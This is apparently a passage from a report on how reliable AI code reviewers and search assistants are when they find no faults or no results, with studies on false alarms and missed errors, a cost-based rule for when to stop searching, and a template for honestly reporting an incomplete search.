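The studies used different models and code, so the instructions explain only part of the difference. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) offers some support that instructions matter. Five older models judged whether code met its requirements, and they rejected correct code more often when they also had to explain and fix any fault.

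A low false-alarm rate doesn't make "no faults found" reliable. In the study by Shen and colleagues, every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every effort setting, although some of those patches may have failed only because the tests were too strict. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, a patch that Opus 5.5 passes at high effort still has about a 9% chance of being wrong.

Security reviewers are harder to assess because nobody can be sure that real code is free of flaws. Yang and colleagues also ran their eight models on a repaired version of each code change. The models still reported findings in many of the repaired versions, but the researchers don't treat this as a false-alarm rate because the code may have contained other flaws. In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), each new pass over the same 50 code changes found real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign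 that there were few left to find.

A second check can remove many false alarms. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) used a language model to review the warnings from a conventional security scanner. False alarms fell from 560 to 64, while recall fell by 3.1%. But models can all agree and still be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 agents that unanimously endorsed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

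For proofreading, ErrorBench has no clean passages, but a tester could measure false alarms by giving the assistant the corrected ones.

### When to stop and what to report

Another search is worth running if its chance of finding something, multiplied by the value of the find, outweighs the effort of searching. After one failure in the earlier example, a second independent search has a 13% chance of success (0.17 × 0.8). After two failures, a third has a 3% chance. If finding an item is worth the effort of 20 searches, a search needs at least a 5% chance of success, so the assistant should run the second search and skip the third.

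In practice, these probabilities will be rough guesses. A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a match and where a match would be. If one source should contain every match, search it first.
2. Check the search method on a few items that are known to exist.
3. Record whether each lookup found matches, found none, returned incomplete results or failed. Retry or replace failed lookups, and don't count them as evidence that nothing exists.
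4. Make each new search different in a way that could matter, such as another source, language or name for the same thing.
5. When searches return only familiar documents, switch to another source.
6. Stop when a complete source has given a clear answer, when another search is no longer worth its cost, or when the budget runs out. Record which of these happened.

The software should enforce as much of this as possible. In *MuninAI* (2026), a framework for research assistants, two attempts to get a result through prompts failed, and a constraint in code then achieved it. The software can also fill in the list of searches from its own records, so the assistant doesn't have to remember them.

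The report should put the conclusion first and make the details available to anyone who wants to check. In this example, a user wants every trial of veltamib, an invented drug, in children under five.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | "I found no trials of veltamib in children under five, but my search was incomplete." |
| Sources searched | Two trial registers and one index of medical journals |
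| Queries | The drug's generic name, brand name and laboratory code, each combined with "child", "infant" and "paediatric" |
| Dates | Searched on 4 December 2026; both registers last updated on 1 December |
| Unreachable or incomplete | One register showed only 100 of its 240 results; three papers were behind a paywall |
| Closest match | A trial in children aged six to eleven |
| Reason for stopping | The search budget ran out |

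The wording of the conclusion should depend on the evidence.

| Evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| A complete source, and a search that would have found any match | "There are none in this register as of 1 December." |
| Several different sources, and a method that found most known items | "I found none, and it is unlikely that any exist." |
| One incomplete source, or a method that nobody has checked | "I found none in this source, but there may be some elsewhere." |
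| An essential lookup that failed or returned incomplete results | "I couldn't complete the search, so I can't say whether there are any." |
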